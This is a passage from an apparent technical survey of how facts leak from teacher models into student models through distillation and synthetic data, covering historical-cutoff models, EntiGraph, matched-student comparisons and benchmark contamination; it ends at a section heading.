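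Even a real increase would not show that knowledge had leaked from Claude to talkie. Tuning also raised talkie's recall of earlier events sixfold, probably because the base model was poor at answering questions. The same sixfold improvement would have raised its recall of later events from three to about 18. Better question answering could therefore explain all nine that the tuned model recalled, though some could still have come from Claude.

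As with claim checking, false alarms can outnumber real leaks when leaks are this rare. If Gemini wrongly accepted 1% of the answers about later events, there would be about ten false leaks. However, a person can easily check nine answers.

A model that recalls little cannot show much leakage, whatever its training data contained. TimeCapsuleLLM, a 1.2-billion-parameter model with an 1875 cutoff, gave no correct answers about later events, but it also passed the relaxed standard on only 0.5% of questions about earlier events. Its result is therefore almost no evidence that its corpus contained no later text. Luo and colleagues note that a model from the same project still printed "Digitized by Google", which must have come from modern scans.

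Asking each question once may also miss some knowledge. In an earlier run, tuned talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, though its account of the legislation was garbled. In the final results, none of its answers about later events passed the strict standard. Repeating the questions would show how much the answers vary.

### Why GPT-1900 does not settle the question

GPT-1900 was tuned to follow instructions using answers that modern models wrote freely. TypewriterLM's tuning answers used almost only words from old source passages. If modern answers leak many facts, GPT-1900 should answer more questions about later events than TypewriterLM, but it answered slightly fewer than either tuned version.

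This doesn't show that modern answers are safe. GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters as TypewriterLM and recalled fewer earlier events, so it may also be worse at recalling leaked ones. The two models were also trained on different text and, because their cutoffs differ, tested on different sets of later events. TypewriterLM's base model could already recall five later events, so its pretraining text could explain most of what the tuned versions recalled.

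There are no recall results for GPT-1900's base model, so we can't tell what the modern answers added. The fairest comparison would be between two copies of the same base model, one tuned on freely written modern answers and the other on vocabulary-restricted ones.

HISTORY-EVENT may also test the wrong things. Modern answers to everyday requests could pass on modern medicine, science or manners without mentioning a dated event from a Wikipedia timeline. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss later social values, which are much harder to elicit and judge than a date.

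### Tracing leaked answers to their source

Luo and colleagues searched TypewriterLM's pretraining text for the source of three leaked answers. One was that Czechoslovakia became a republic in November 1918. They found a passage about the new republic in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of TypewriterLM had described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

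Both volumes had entered the collection because of how libraries record dates. A book's main date is usually the year it was printed, but for a journal or series it can be the year the first volume appeared. The researchers' filter applied that year to every volume, so it accepted volumes from long after 1913.

This makes the pretraining text a convincing explanation, but it doesn't prove that those passages taught the model the facts. The passage on Czechoslovakia dates the declaration to 18 October 1918, while TypewriterLM gave 27 November. The model may have garbled the date or learned about the republic from another source. Retraining the model without the misdated volumes would test this directly.

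The third answer, from the version tuned on 287,860 examples, correctly gave 1919 as the year the International Labour Organization was founded. Misdated pretraining text is again the obvious candidate for the source, but the researchers have not found it, so they can't rule out the tuning data.

### Does the model write like its period?

A model might avoid stating later facts but still write in a modern way. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts from the period, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and fiction. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. In some, the model fills in a missing phrase, and in others it writes a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced. Another 62 test whether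 the model declines to answer when the information was not yet known.

For models whose probabilities were available, the researchers checked whether the model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. They also had models write open-ended answers, then used Claude to judge the content and specially trained classifiers to judge the style.

Tuning with Claude seems to have done little to modernise talkie's prose, judging by the probability scores. The base model chose the authentic text in 39.5% of the fill-in questions and the tuned model in 37.4%, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues had trained on modern web text.

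These scores also support the view that tuning improved talkie's ability to answer questions rather than its knowledge. On the questions about knowledge and inference, its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 25.1% when the researchers compared probabilities, and rose only from 20.3% to 22.6% when it answered freely. However, tuning can distort a model's probabilities, as it did for TypewriterLM, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that talkie lost knowledge.

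The free answers are a poor test of whether a model has a cutoff, because a model with knowledge of events after 1930 can still write as if it had none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on the knowledge questions and 99.3 out of 100 for matching the style of the requested date. Tuned talkie scored only 87.7 on the style measure, and its answers sounded about 13 years too modern on average. That isn't necessarily leakage. Underwood and colleagues think talkie's training text probably contains more from the later part of the period.

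Another classifier measured how closely the answers resembled human writing rather than a language model's. Base talkie scored 32.6 out of 100 and tuned talkie scored 32.1. The base model scored about as low without ever having trained on Claude's output, so the tuned model's low score is not a sign of Claude's influence.

Tuned talkie scored 32.9 at writing passages for a given context, compared with 12.6 for the base model. But Claude judged those passages and had also helped to train the tuned model. Underwood and colleagues say they would need a different judge to evaluate Anthropic's own models. The same caution should apply to talkie, given the evidence that judges can favour their own students.

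### Adding later text on purpose

None of these results shows how much leakage must be present before a test detects it. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) investigated this by adding later text to a model's training data. The paper describes a historical model trained on 12,262 Chinese books that Liu selected as written before 1840. No language model wrote any of the training text, so the experiment concerns leakage from misdated sources rather than from a teacher, but the same approach would work for both.

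The main test used the year-by-year annals for 1645 to 1911 from a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. Some passages are hard for any model to predict, so Liu divided each model's surprise per character by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. Lüshi-1840's relative surprise was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a ratio of 1.38. For four other modern models, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01.

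Liu then trained two smaller models on the same books, but gave one an extra 34.3 million characters of later court records and books. This increased its training text by 2.7% and reduced the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. Events up to the 1810s were about equally surprising to the two models, but the results diverged in the 1820s, where the added records began. The test can therefore detect later text, at least in this quantity.

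None of Liu's tests of the main model revealed the smaller amounts of later writing in its training data. When Liu searched the training books for signs of such writing, at least four books appeared to date from after 1840, and a medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. The four books made up only 0.05% of the text.

A test can also miss a large amount of later text if its questions cover the wrong facts. Liu asked models to match people with their courtesy names, additional names used by educated people in pre-modern China. For people born after 1840, the model with the extra text was right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and did no better than the model without it. The added court records rarely mention courtesy names, so the model had little chance to learn them. Similarly, questions about famous events may reveal little about what talkie learned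 from its conversations with Claude. A better test would cover the subjects that came up in those conversations.

One well-chosen question sometimes detects leakage better than a large test. Liu's first model was meant to have the same cutoff, but errors in dating its books had let in thousands of references to later emperors. Given a list of Qing reign names up to the one in use in 1840, it predicted the first character of the next reign name. The corrected model ranked that character 203rd. None of Liu's other tests exposed the first model's contamination.

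### Comparing matched students

A developer can learn more by training two students that differ only in which teacher writes their data. Both start from the same weights and train on similar amounts of text about the same documents, but only one of the teachers knows the relevant facts from outside those documents. The developer then asks both students about facts inside and outside the documents, using only questions that the starting model could not answer.

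The following results are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Type of question | Student of informed teacher | Student of uninformed teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the source | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Facts outside the source that only the informed teacher knows | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| Facts that neither the source nor either teacher contains | 7% | 6% | 1 point |

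The first row suggests that the informed teacher was better at teaching the source. The second row includes the leakage, but a student may also score higher because it has learned to guess better or follow the answer format. The third row measures that effect, because no teacher could have supplied those facts. Subtracting the third row from the second leaves an estimated leakage of 7 points.

The outside questions should include facts closely related to the source, such as the fate of a ship it mentions, because a teacher is most likely to add those. The developer should also train several pairs of students with different random seeds. Otherwise, an ordinary difference between two training runs could look like leakage.

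Comparing a student only with its earlier self can understate or overstate leakage, as results from Mansurov and colleagues show. Their smallest student scored 50.0% on the ARC-Challenge science test before training. After training on general answers, it scored 57.3% if the teacher had been trained on the test and 49.2% if the teacher was an ordinary one. The before-and-after gain of 7.3 points was therefore smaller than the 8.0-point difference between the matched students. On GPQA, the before-and-after gain overstated leakage, because more than half of the same student's gain from training on number sequences also appeared with an ordinary teacher.

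*Training on the Test Model* (2024) applied this design to models that rank search results. Students of teachers whose training data included test items did significantly better than students of clean teachers, even when those items made up less than 0.1% of the training examples. The effect appeared even with a method that taught students the order of the teacher's rankings. A matched comparison can therefore detect the effects of very small amounts of contamination, at least when the contamination consists of test items.

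### Detecting records that only the teacher saw

Researchers can also use the matched design to look for traces of individual documents. *Leaky Students* examines a form of distillation in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The teacher also sees a reference answer that the student never sees, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. The study tests for membership inference, in which someone who already has a record can tell from the finished student that the teacher used it.

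The method starts by training eight reference models in the same way as the student, but without the record in question. The student then writes eight answers to the record's prompt, with the reference answer available. For each token in those answers, the researchers compute

d = log p(student) − max log p(reference),

where the maximum is over the eight reference models. A positive d means that the student found the token more likely than any reference model did. The final score averages these gaps across the answers, but gives negative gaps only a small weight.

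The researchers compare the student with the reference models rather than with the model it started from, because training on any similar record can change the student's probabilities. A student trained on thousands of medical cases assigns many medical phrases a higher probability than it did before. The reference models have learned those phrases too, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the record itself.

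The signal is confined to a few tokens. For one student trained on mathematics, only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap, and about 83% of the tokens with the largest gaps came from answers to records that the teacher had used. Averaging surprise over every token hid the signal completely. HISTORY-EVENT's surprise scores could hide a signal in the same way, because a model that had learned only an event's date might show lower surprise on just the last few characters.

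The researchers tested 15 students on equal numbers of records that the teacher had and had not used. They measured accuracy as the probability that a used record scores higher than an unused one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Their method, which analyses answers newly written by the student, averaged 0.875. The best existing method for each student averaged 0.614, rising to 0.826 when applied to the same new answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from examining what the student writes instead of the probability it assigns to the reference answer. A version that used only the student's text, without its probabilities, still scored between 0.66 and 0.85.

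These results don't show that the student can state the record's contents. The information also came from the teacher's prompt, so this is a privacy leak rather than a leak of knowledge stored in the teacher's weights.

A developer could adapt the method to look for leaked facts. For the *Titanic*, this would mean training several control students on text from a teacher that doesn't know about the sinking. If the main student gave the word "sank" a much higher probability than any of the controls, the informed teacher would be the likely source. This would require training more models, but it could reveal a fact the student has partly learned and doesn't yet state in its answers.

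### Identifying the teacher

Sometimes a developer doesn't know which teacher a student learned from, or whether it had one. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identify likely teachers by comparing a student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how much more predictable each set is to the student than to the earlier version. The candidate whose answers show the largest increase is the most likely teacher.

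The comparison is necessary because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. The researchers trained students on text from three teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher from a list of four. Using only the student's own probabilities, they failed for every student of two of the teachers. When they compared those probabilities with the earlier version's, they identified the teacher of all 19 students. With the same method, they also correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven publicly released students they tested.

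Deciding whether a student had any of the candidates as its teacher is harder, because the researchers must choose how large an improvement counts as evidence. They classified 63 of 76 cases correctly when they set this threshold using other students of the same teachers, but only 46 when the teacher was new. The method also assumes that the student had only one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training. It failed completely for DeepSeek-R1's students when the researchers had only R1's final answers and not its written reasoning.

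Researchers can identify a student's teacher correctly and still know little about which facts the student learned. In one experiment, they could identify the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 answers to mathematics problems. So a student can pick up a teacher's way of writing long before it learns much of what the teacher knows. If the method identified Claude as one of talkie's teachers, it would confirm what Levine and colleagues have already disclosed, but it would not show whether talkie learned about Roosevelt from Claude.

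## Separating the document's contribution from the teacher's

When a student improves after training on a teacher's text about a company manual, the manual may not be the cause. The teacher may have supplied the same facts from its own training, or the student may just have become better at answering questions.

What caused the student's gain is a slightly different question from whether knowledge leaked. If the teacher read the manual during its own training and now repeats it from memory, nothing leaks, because everything it writes is in the manual. The student's gain would still overstate how well the method works on documents the teacher has not seen. Conversely, a student might learn the manual entirely from the source but also pick up hundreds of outside facts, which a test about the manual would not reveal.

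### How EntiGraph works

The best-studied case is EntiGraph, the method Yang and colleagues used to expand 265 articles and short books into training text with GPT-4 Turbo. The originals contain only 1.3 million tokens, and most of their facts appear once or twice, too few times for a model to learn them reliably. EntiGraph restates the material from many angles, in two steps.

In the first step, entity extraction, the teacher reads a document and lists its important people, places and concepts. For the April 1912 paragraph, the list might include the *Titanic*, the White Star Line, Southampton and Cherbourg. In the second step, relation analysis, the teacher receives the document again with two or three of those entities and explains how they are related in the text. A document with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, so the output can grow very large. The 1.3 million tokens became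 455 million, about 350 times as many.

Relation analysis also gives the teacher many chances to add information that isn't in the document. The 1912 paragraph contains almost nothing about how Southampton relates to Cherbourg, so a teacher that has to write a whole passage on the two ports may add facts it learned in training.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, for two passes over the synthetic text, mixing in some ordinary web text to prevent forgetting. They then asked it 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents. Each question named the article and its author but did not include the article's text.

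| Model | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B after training on EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.81% |
| GPT-4 | 51.30% |

Training on the original documents alone made Llama slightly worse. Training on GPT-4's paraphrases of them helped, but much less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text. So text from GPT-4 is not enough by itself to produce EntiGraph's gain. GPT-4's memory could still be the cause, though, because writing an essay about two entities gives it far more chances to add facts it remembers than paraphrasing does.

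The researchers also let both versions of Llama search the documents while answering, and the search system found the right article for nearly every question. With search, the untrained version scored 60.35% and the trained version scored 62.60%. EntiGraph training without search had therefore produced about 80% of the improvement that search gave the untrained version.

### Beating the teacher's own score

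The trained student beat GPT-4's closed-book score by about five points. Yang and colleagues conclude that distilling GPT-4's knowledge cannot fully explain this. They are probably right, but their argument has a gap, because a student can beat its teacher by combining the teacher's knowledge with its own.

The formula k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75 corrects a model's accuracy, a, for random guessing, where k is the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. Llama's corrected score rose from 19.3% before training to 41.6% afterwards, above GPT-4's 35.1%. If GPT-4 had passed on all its knowledge and the documents had contributed nothing, the student's final score would depend on how much of Llama's original knowledge GPT-4 lacked.

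| Overlap between Llama's knowledge and GPT-4's | Share the student would know | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 knew everything Llama knew | 35.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 lacked a third of what Llama knew | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| They overlapped only by chance | 47.6% | 60.7% |
| They did not overlap at all | 54.4% | 65.8% |

The student could therefore have reached 56% without learning anything from the documents, if GPT-4 lacked a third of Llama's knowledge. This is unlikely, because Llama is a much smaller model and probably had little knowledge of these texts that GPT-4 lacked, and because GPT-4 would also have had to pass on all of its own knowledge of them. But comparing the scores does not give an estimate of how much GPT-4's prior knowledge contributed.

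GPT-4's closed-book score may also understate how much of its own knowledge it could contribute. Each document was in its context while it wrote, and a name or scene might trigger recall that a question alone would not.

The score is even less informative about leakage, because every question is about the documents. If the synthetic text mentioned that a science fiction story's author later won a prize, no question would test for it.

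Better evidence on leakage comes from a small check in Yang (2026), *Continually Self-Improving AI*, the doctoral thesis of one of EntiGraph's inventors. Members of the team read 150 random sentences from the synthetic text. They judged 53% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives, and found that the source article supported 94.4% of the rest. The team's earlier fact-check had looked only for false statements, but checking for support in the article could also catch true additions.

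Only about four of the roughly 70 factual sentences lacked support. The 95% interval for the unsupported share is about 1% to 11%, and Yang doesn't report how many of the unsupported sentences were true. Even a low rate could matter in a dataset this large. If sentences average 25 tokens, the full text contains nearly half a million unsupported factual sentences at the measured rate. If one in ten of them is true, GPT-4 added almost 50,000 leaked statements, or about 180 per document.

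### A generator about as strong as the student

Yang's thesis also describes a stronger test of where the gains came from. Yang replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of the same size and family as the student, and used it to generate 334 million tokens with the same two steps. The student's accuracy still rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of text doubled, with no sign of levelling off, and again ended above GPT-4's closed-book score.

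A generator of that size is unlikely to have memorized much more about 265 obscure texts than the student has, so this result is good evidence that most of the gain came from the documents rather than the teacher's memory.

GPT-4's text still produced higher accuracy than the same amount of Llama's text, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount grew. If accuracy follows a + b log n, where n is the number of tokens, a constant gap means that matching the accuracy from GPT-4's text would take a fixed multiple of its token count in Llama's text. This would be expected if GPT-4 read the documents more accurately or explained them better. If GPT-4 had kept supplying facts that Llama lacked, the gap should have widened, although supplying many such facts early on could also produce a constant gap.

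The generator and the student were closely related models, which gives the control a weakness that a stronger generator would have avoided. Alemohammad and colleagues found that text from a closely related model can improve a student even when it teaches no new facts. To measure that effect, a researcher could have the same generator write text about 265 other books, train the student on it, and then test the student on the original books.

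Another useful experiment would measure GPT-4's prior knowledge directly, by having it write the same kinds of essays from only a title, an author and a list of entities, without the document. If a student trained on these essays improved more on the questions than one trained on unrelated text, the extra improvement would have to come from GPT-4's prior knowledge.

Yang also applied EntiGraph to 15 transcripts of Coursera lectures on subjects such as machine learning, and the student's accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87%. A strong teacher has been trained on many other sources about machine learning, so this gain is harder to attribute to the transcripts than a gain on questions about a little-known story would be.

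### Filling in what the source implies

Rewriting a document can teach a student more than the document itself. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which the teacher never adds outside information. Each entity is a point, and each relation stated in the source is an arrow from one point to another. The student memorises every arrow in its training data but infers no others, so training on the source alone teaches it only the stated relations.

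In each round, the teacher then picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of arrows from one to the other. If it finds one, it writes down a direct link from the starting entity to every entity along the way. Otherwise it writes nothing. Over many rounds, the synthetic text fills in the deductive closure of the source.

Suppose a 1912 article mentions the *Titanic*, the White Star Line, the International Mercantile Marine Company and the banker J. P. Morgan. The article says that the White Star Line controls the ship and that International Mercantile Marine controls the White Star Line, but it doesn't connect Morgan to any of them. The teacher learned in its own training that Morgan controlled International Mercantile Marine, and it adds that one link.

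| Link | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* → White Star Line | Stated | Stated |
| White Star Line → International Mercantile Marine | Stated | Stated |
| *Titanic* → International Mercantile Marine | Implied | Implied |
| International Mercantile Marine → Morgan | Absent | Leaked |
| White Star Line → Morgan | Absent | Follows from the leak |
| *Titanic* → Morgan | Absent | Follows from the leak |

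One remembered fact doubles the number of links the student can learn, from three to six out of a possible 12. A leaked link from u to v can add up to a × b links, where a counts u and every entity that leads to it, and b counts v and every entity it leads to. In this example, that is 3 × 1. A leak between two separate groups of 50 entities could add 2,500 links if every other entity in the first group led to u and v led to every other entity in the second.

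The leak can also help the student learn what the article itself implies. Without it, the teacher writes the implied link from the *Titanic* to International Mercantile Marine only when it picks that pair, a 1-in-12 chance each round. The link then has a 58% chance of being in the data after ten rounds. With the leak, this rises to 84%, because the teacher also writes the link when it picks the *Titanic* and Morgan, whose chain passes through the company. A student's better score on questions about the article could therefore be partly due to leakage, even if the article supports every answer.

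In a large graph, the closure can be far bigger than the source. Let each of V entities have λ outgoing arrows on average, with λ greater than 1. The source then states about λ/V of all possible links. As V grows, the share of pairs joined by some chain approaches (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of

ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)).

With 100 entities and three outgoing arrows each, the source contains only 3% of the possible links, but its closure contains about 88% according to the formula. Rewriting can therefore teach a student a lot without adding outside facts, at least if the student infers nothing by itself.

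The model predicts that accuracy will rise quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally level off. Its formula closely fits the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured up to 455 million tokens. The model assumes there is no leakage, because its teacher can only follow links from the source. A few leaked links would produce a similar curve with a higher ceiling, so the close fit is not evidence that GPT-4 used only the documents.

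### Larger generators in pretraining

Another way to look for the teacher's contribution is to vary how much the teacher knows. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues did this in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), while developing FinePhrase, an open dataset of rewritten web text. They had five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 rewrite web pages as mathematical word problems with solutions. They then trained models from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The table shows these models' average scores across 12 benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

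| Generator parameters | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator was clearly worse, but increasing the size beyond 1 billion parameters brought no consistent benefit. In separate runs, scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points across random seeds, so some of the differences among the larger generators are probably noise. A model with 27 billion parameters stores far more facts than one with 1 billion, so those extra facts are unlikely to be a major reason the data helps.

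Generators of the same size differed more. SmolLM2 and Qwen3 each had 1.7 billion parameters, but students trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55 across four rewriting formats, compared with 14.49 for Qwen3's. Qwen3 followed the instructions better. All 1,000 of its word problems that the researchers examined had a complete solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's. But 115 of Qwen3's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than consistency, which would mean that how a generator writes affects students more than what it knows.

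The one exception was a prompt that told the generator to act as an expert, plan improvements to a page and then rewrite it in the original author's voice. With this prompt, the 4-billion-parameter generator scored 14.58 and the 1-billion-parameter one scored 13.72. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to the complicated instructions. The prompt gives the generator more freedom to add material, so the larger model's knowledge could have helped too.

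*BeyondWeb*, a report by the data company DatologyAI, found a similar limit. Its synthetic data improved when the rewriting model grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, but hardly improved further at 8 billion. The company also compared simple summaries of web pages with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a larger model wrote mostly from its own knowledge. Students trained on the summaries did nearly as well as those trained on Cosmopedia. DatologyAI takes this as evidence that synthetic data does more than distill the teacher's knowledge. However, the summaries also contained facts from the web pages, so the two datasets differed in more than their source of knowledge.

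The evidence on text that goes beyond the source is mixed. *BeyondWeb* reports that having a model continue web pages, which requires it to add new material, was little better than repeating the original pages. But when Niklaus and colleagues tried both continuation and summarization, continuations scored higher than summaries (13.73 versus 13.01).

These experiments show that a teacher's extra knowledge is not what makes rewritten web text useful, but they can't rule out that some of it leaks. Average benchmark scores would barely change if the teacher added a few thousand facts of its own to billions of tokens, and a student trained on only 21 billion tokens would learn few rare facts from any source.

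### Gains without a better informed teacher

If a student improves with a teacher that knows no more than it does, leakage from a stronger model cannot be the reason. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested this with logit distillation. They trained 24 teachers with between 0.7 billion and 8 billion parameters on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens of educational web text. Each teacher then helped to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from the same collection. The student learned partly from the text and partly from the teacher's probabilities, minimising

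(1 − α) × text loss + α × distillation loss.

A larger α gives the teacher more influence. The table compares the resulting students with one trained on the text alone. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so an improvement means a decrease. All the figures are relative changes.

| Teacher | Improvement in perplexity on other kinds of text | Improvement in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
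| 0.7B parameters, 30B tokens | −0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.7B parameters, 50B tokens (same as the student) | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.7B parameters, 300B tokens | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 8B parameters, 30B tokens | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 8B parameters, 300B tokens | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The student improved even when the teacher was the same size and had been trained on the same amount of text. The student's benchmark accuracy was lower with the best-trained large teacher than with a smaller teacher trained for just as long. As with the rewriting models, teachers with more knowledge were not reliably better.

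The accuracy gains are small, since a 1.5% relative increase on a score of about 40% is only 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best result on each measure, which makes small gains look slightly larger. The improvement in perplexity for the matched teacher is more convincing, but the teacher and student were trained on different samples from the collection, so the teacher may have learned some facts from pages that were not in the student's sample.

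In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method of the same name that uses no outside teacher. They first train a model on a fixed collection of documents and find pairs of related documents in that collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements its ideas. They then train the model to write one document in a pair when given the other. Finally, the model writes new documents based on ones from the collection, and they train a fresh model on both the original and new documents.

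The researchers tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model. In the larger experiment, the bootstrapped model had access to 50 billion tokens of original text and trained on 1 trillion tokens in total. They compared it, using equal compute, with a model trained on the same original text 20 times and an "oracle" that had access to up to 20 times as much original text. The bootstrapped model consistently did better than the one trained on repeated text, and according to Yang's thesis, the method closed up to 60% of the gap to the oracle.

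No stronger model wrote any of the training text, so the improvement shows how much a developer can gain by reorganising existing information. If the tool that matched related documents had been trained on other text, that text could have influenced the pairings, but the tool added no text of its own.

With this method, the writing model has no knowledge from outside the collection to leak, but it can still leak facts from one document into text it writes from another. For example, given the newspaper paragraph from the first week of April 1912, it might mention the sinking because it was trained on a later newspaper in the same collection. The student would probably learn about the sinking from that newspaper anyway. But a developer who wanted a model with an early cutoff would have to remove the later newspaper before training the writing model, not just avoid using it as a prompt.

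### Giving the teacher the wrong solution

Researchers can know exactly what extra information a teacher has and still be wrong about whether the student learned it. *Leaky Students* studies a method in which a teacher that has seen the solution guides the student's own attempt token by token. In a version of this method called on-policy self-distillation, the student and teacher start as the same model, so it is natural to assume that the student improves by learning from the solution.

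Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* by changing what the teacher saw. They trained Qwen3-4B on math problems and evaluated it on three sets of competition questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
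| No training, for comparison | 23.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| Full solution to the same problem | 30.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Only the final answer | 18.7 | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Solutions to other mathematical problems | 31.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| One unrelated problem, with an error in its solution | 36.0 | 34.9 | 18.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | 20.2 | 8.7 |

Solutions to other problems worked at least as well as the solution to the given problem, and the final answer alone did not help. The student seems to have learned how a model behaves after reading a worked mathematical solution, rather than the solution's contents.

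The collapse when the teacher saw no extra information is puzzling. A student and teacher with the same weights and information should start out agreeing, leaving the student little to learn. Something else in the training procedure may have caused the collapse, so the untrained model is a safer baseline than this control.

The result was different for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Ichihara and colleagues followed an earlier recipe in which the teacher used an extended reasoning mode and the student did not. The student improved even when the teacher saw only the problem or the final answer, so the teacher's mode could account for gains that a researcher might otherwise credit to the solutions.

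Each result comes from a single training run, and each test has only 30 problems, so small differences between the conditions mean little. But the 8-billion-parameter version also scored higher on AIME 2024 with solutions to other problems (55.8%) than with the matching solutions (45.0%).

The same kind of swap would work for documents. A developer could train one student on text about the company's manual and another on similar text about a different company's manual, then ask both about the first company's products. Any improvement they share would come from better question answering or general knowledge of the field. Only the first student's extra improvement could come from the manual's contents, though some of that could still come from the teacher's memory of the products.

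### When the teacher has seen the test

All of these comparisons rely on test scores, which are misleading if the teacher has already trained on the test. *Training on the Test Model* shows how much this effect can vary. The 2024 study compared search-ranking students that had clean teachers with students that had tainted ones, each of which had also trained on the human relevance judgements from a standard test.

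The table shows results for students with the same design as the teacher. The scores measure the quality of the top ten search results, where 1 is perfect.

| What the student learned to match | COVID-19 test, clean teacher | COVID-19 test, tainted teacher | General test from 2020, clean teacher | General test from 2020, tainted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between the teacher's scores | 0.610 | 0.690 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
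| The teacher's distribution of scores | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.704 | 0.713 |
| Only the order of the documents | 0.604 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.686 |

On the COVID-19 test, the tainted teacher raised every student's score. The effect was largest for the student that was given only the order of the documents, which is often all a developer can get from a commercial model. On the 2020 test, the tainted teacher had no consistent effect on the students' scores, and it scored slightly lower than the clean teacher itself.

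Part of the increase may come from better training rather than knowledge of the test. Students that learned from score distributions reached 0.612 and 0.623 on the COVID-19 test when their teachers had seen one of two other tests instead, compared with 0.606 when the teacher was clean. Extra human judgements therefore seem to help a little in general, which could explain up to 0.017 of the 0.051 increase in the second row.

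On the COVID-19 test, the same students' top ten results improved, but a measure of the whole ranking fell from about 0.16 to 0.09. A developer who looked only at the top ten would have missed this decline.

A month later, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji extended the concern from search engines to general benchmarks with their "data laundering" experiment. The 2026 follow-up found a much smaller effect through ordinary text and possibly some effect through number sequences.

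Common checks for contamination do not address this problem. Niklaus and colleagues searched their rewritten web pages for word sequences that also appear in benchmarks and found 735 matching documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the original pages. That is reassuring about copied questions, but the search would miss a memorised test's answers if the generator restated them in new words. It would also miss any general skill at that kind of question that the generator could pass on. A developer who can't inspect the teacher's training data would need to use test questions written after the teacher's training ended.

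## Restricting the teacher to the source document

A developer who wants a student to learn only what a document contains can keep the strong teacher and limit what it writes. The weakest limit is a sentence in the prompt telling the teacher to use only the document, and the strictest is a filter that rejects any answer containing a word that isn't in the source passage. Tighter limits stop more leakage but can reject text that the document supports.

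### Telling the teacher to use only the document

Source-only prompting gives the teacher the document and an instruction to write nothing that goes beyond it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, had a small model rewrite web pages this way, instructing it to keep the facts, reasoning and examples and to add no claims or explanations of its own.

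An instruction to use only the source document is easy to add, and Jeripity Venkata found that capable models usually obey it when a document contradicts their memory. Vectara's tests of summaries suggest that the instruction is less reliable in ordinary writing.

Small models can change the source's meaning considerably when they rewrite it. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 web texts into eight groups by meaning and checked whether each rewrite still belonged to the same group as its original. Guided only by the prompt, OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, kept 42.2% of the texts in their groups. It turned one numbered list of tips for calming exam nerves into general advice about resilience. Such a small model has little knowledge to leak, so these changes are mostly failures to follow instructions.

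Models also produce unsupported text when asked to do more than rewrite a document. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, had models write questions, summary requests and other tasks about excerpts from documents, then searched each excerpt for supporting text. When Qwen3-32B wrote the items, they found no reliable support for 11.8% of those about a research paper, 2.9% of those about long clinical records and 1.0% of those about a set of scientific articles. These figures include both true and invented additions. Qwen3-32B also did the searching, so it may have overlooked some of its own additions.

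### Having the teacher check its own answers
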